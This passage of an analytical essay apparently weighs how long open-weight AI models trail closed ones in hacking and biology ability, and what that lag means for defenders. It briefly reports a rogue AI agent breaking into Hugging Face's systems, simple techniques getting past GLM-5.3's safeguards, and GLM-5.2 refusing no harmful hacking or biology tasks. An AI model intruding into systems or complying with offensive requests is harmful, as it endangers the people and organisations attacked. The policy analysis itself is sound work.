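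The GLM models do not refute the suggestion about K3, however. Z.ai was not among the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation in February and June. If it relied less on Claude's answers than Moonshot did, it had more reason to train hacking skill directly, and its models would be better at hacking for the reason The Decoder gives. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) treats the earlier GLM-5.1 as a counterexample to the White House's claim that distilled models fall short of the originals, but this assumes that GLM-5.1 was distilled.

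A simpler explanation for K3's weakness is that Moonshot gave hacking a low priority. Its published results for K3 included no hacking tests, and it removed hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights. A lack of examples from Claude may have contributed, but it doesn't seem to hold open-weight models back in hacking for long.

### The lag as preparation time

Providers can monitor closed models, but nobody can monitor every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have a similar tool without safeguards. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to CyberScoop.

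The lag is an upper limit on this preparation time. Some attackers already get access to closed models, for instance through illegal resellers, and finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six recent Firefox releases after Mozilla had published the fixes but before it had shipped them to users. If defenders take two months to find a flaw and two more to install the fix everywhere, a four-month lag leaves them no spare time.

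Planning also requires estimating the forward-looking lag, and past lags are only a rough guide to it. Mythos Preview is a useful test case because it was a large jump and AISI had declined to predict how soon open-weight models would follow. According to Anthropic, they took about five months, which is within AISI's range. But GLM-5.3 still scored 24 points below the later Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, so it had not caught up with the closed frontier of August. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned of another large advance, and the wait for an open-weight equivalent of those newer abilities has only just begun.

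### Can restricted releases buy more time?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software with it. Whether this lengthened the preparation time depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done:

- Suppose Anthropic would have kept the model private until Fable 5, its first public model of about the same general ability, came out on 9 June. Defenders would then have had 80 days before GLM-5.3's weights were due on 28 August. The restricted launch on 7 April gave them 143.
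- Suppose instead that Anthropic would have released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April. Defenders would still have had 143 days before the open-weight model. The restriction meant that for the first 63 of them, ordinary customers, including some attackers, did not have the model even with safeguards.

A restricted release could also slow followers by giving them fewer of the model's answers to train on. Z.ai's account of how it trained GLM-5.3 suggests that this effect is limited for hacking skills.

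Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that progress in open-weight models undercuts the case for restricting closed ones. That is right if the aim is to keep an ability from attackers permanently, but 63 extra days are still worth having if defenders use them to fix serious flaws. Open-weight developers can give defenders a similar head start by releasing their weights later. Z.ai delayed its weights by two weeks, which was short compared with the four to seven months that defenders already had from the lag.

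The value of the delay also depends on the safeguards of the closed models released in the meantime. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but GLM-5.3's result fits a wider pattern, since K3 also attempted the hacking tasks that AISI and CAISI gave it.

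### Defenders use open-weight models too

Open-weight models let a company examine its own code and systems without sending them to an AI provider. Baptista and Chen report that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems. According to Aspen Digital, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 did well compared with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating incidents and finding flaws, and cost half as much.

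This is a good reason not to judge open-weight models only by the harm they can do. It is a weaker objection to the preparation-time argument, because defenders who can use closed models already have stronger tools during the lag. Open-weight releases most help defenders who cannot afford closed models, are not allowed to send their data abroad, or have requests blocked by the closed models' filters.

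It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that AI's cyber risks had begun to materialise. But Lambert also thought the strain on security teams looked like a sign that the system was working, as more people joined the effort to fix flaws.

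### Does the cost of large models protect anyone?

Even at four bits per parameter, K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than two servers with eight H100 chips each can hold. But attackers can rent computing power, and they might pay little for it. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, according to AISI's figures. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Firefox exploits at roughly $1,000 for each release.

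Cost therefore probably stops some hobbyists but not organised criminals or governments. Hosting companies add a little more protection, because they could in principle monitor attackers who rent a model from them. Attackers can avoid this monitoring by renting bare servers and installing the weights themselves.

### Absolute ability and actual misuse

An open-weight model can be dangerous even if it trails the closed frontier. K3 was far behind the leading models on average but still completed The Last Ones in one run out of ten. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, ten runs would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The test network had no active defenders, and in a real network the failed attempts might alert them. Still, the result suggests that K3 can attack small, poorly protected networks.

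The lag also corresponds to a modest difference in ability. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can complete tasks 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the best open models can. According to Aspen Digital, the security company XBOW said GLM-5.2 was not the next Mythos but would have been if it had come out half a year earlier. Attackers can still do the same things with a model after better ones come out.

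Evidence from Britain supports this. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. On 24 November, however, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It linked the attackers' lower costs to widely available attack software used with cheap open models or with access to models bought from illegal resellers.

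The rise began soon after GLM-5.3's weights were due, but the timing alone does not show that GLM-5.3 caused it. The NCSC did not separate attacks using open-weight models from those using resold access, and the attack software had also spread. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and basic security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. So most of these attacks probably did not need frontier ability, and a lag a few months longer would have prevented few of them. The lag matters more for rarer attacks that only the best models can carry out, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected software.

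### Biology

At least one rough estimate of the lag covers biology. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by only a few months on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses.

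The estimate of "a few months" covers a single model, so it is much weaker evidence than the series of measurements for hacking and cannot show whether the lag in biology is growing or shrinking. The cyber figures are not a substitute, since AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. Absolute ability may again matter more than the lag. AISI reported in December 2025 that models already outperformed PhD-level experts on some open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and on troubleshooting laboratory work. An open-weight model several months behind could therefore still give expert-level advice, though answering questions is not the same as doing laboratory work.
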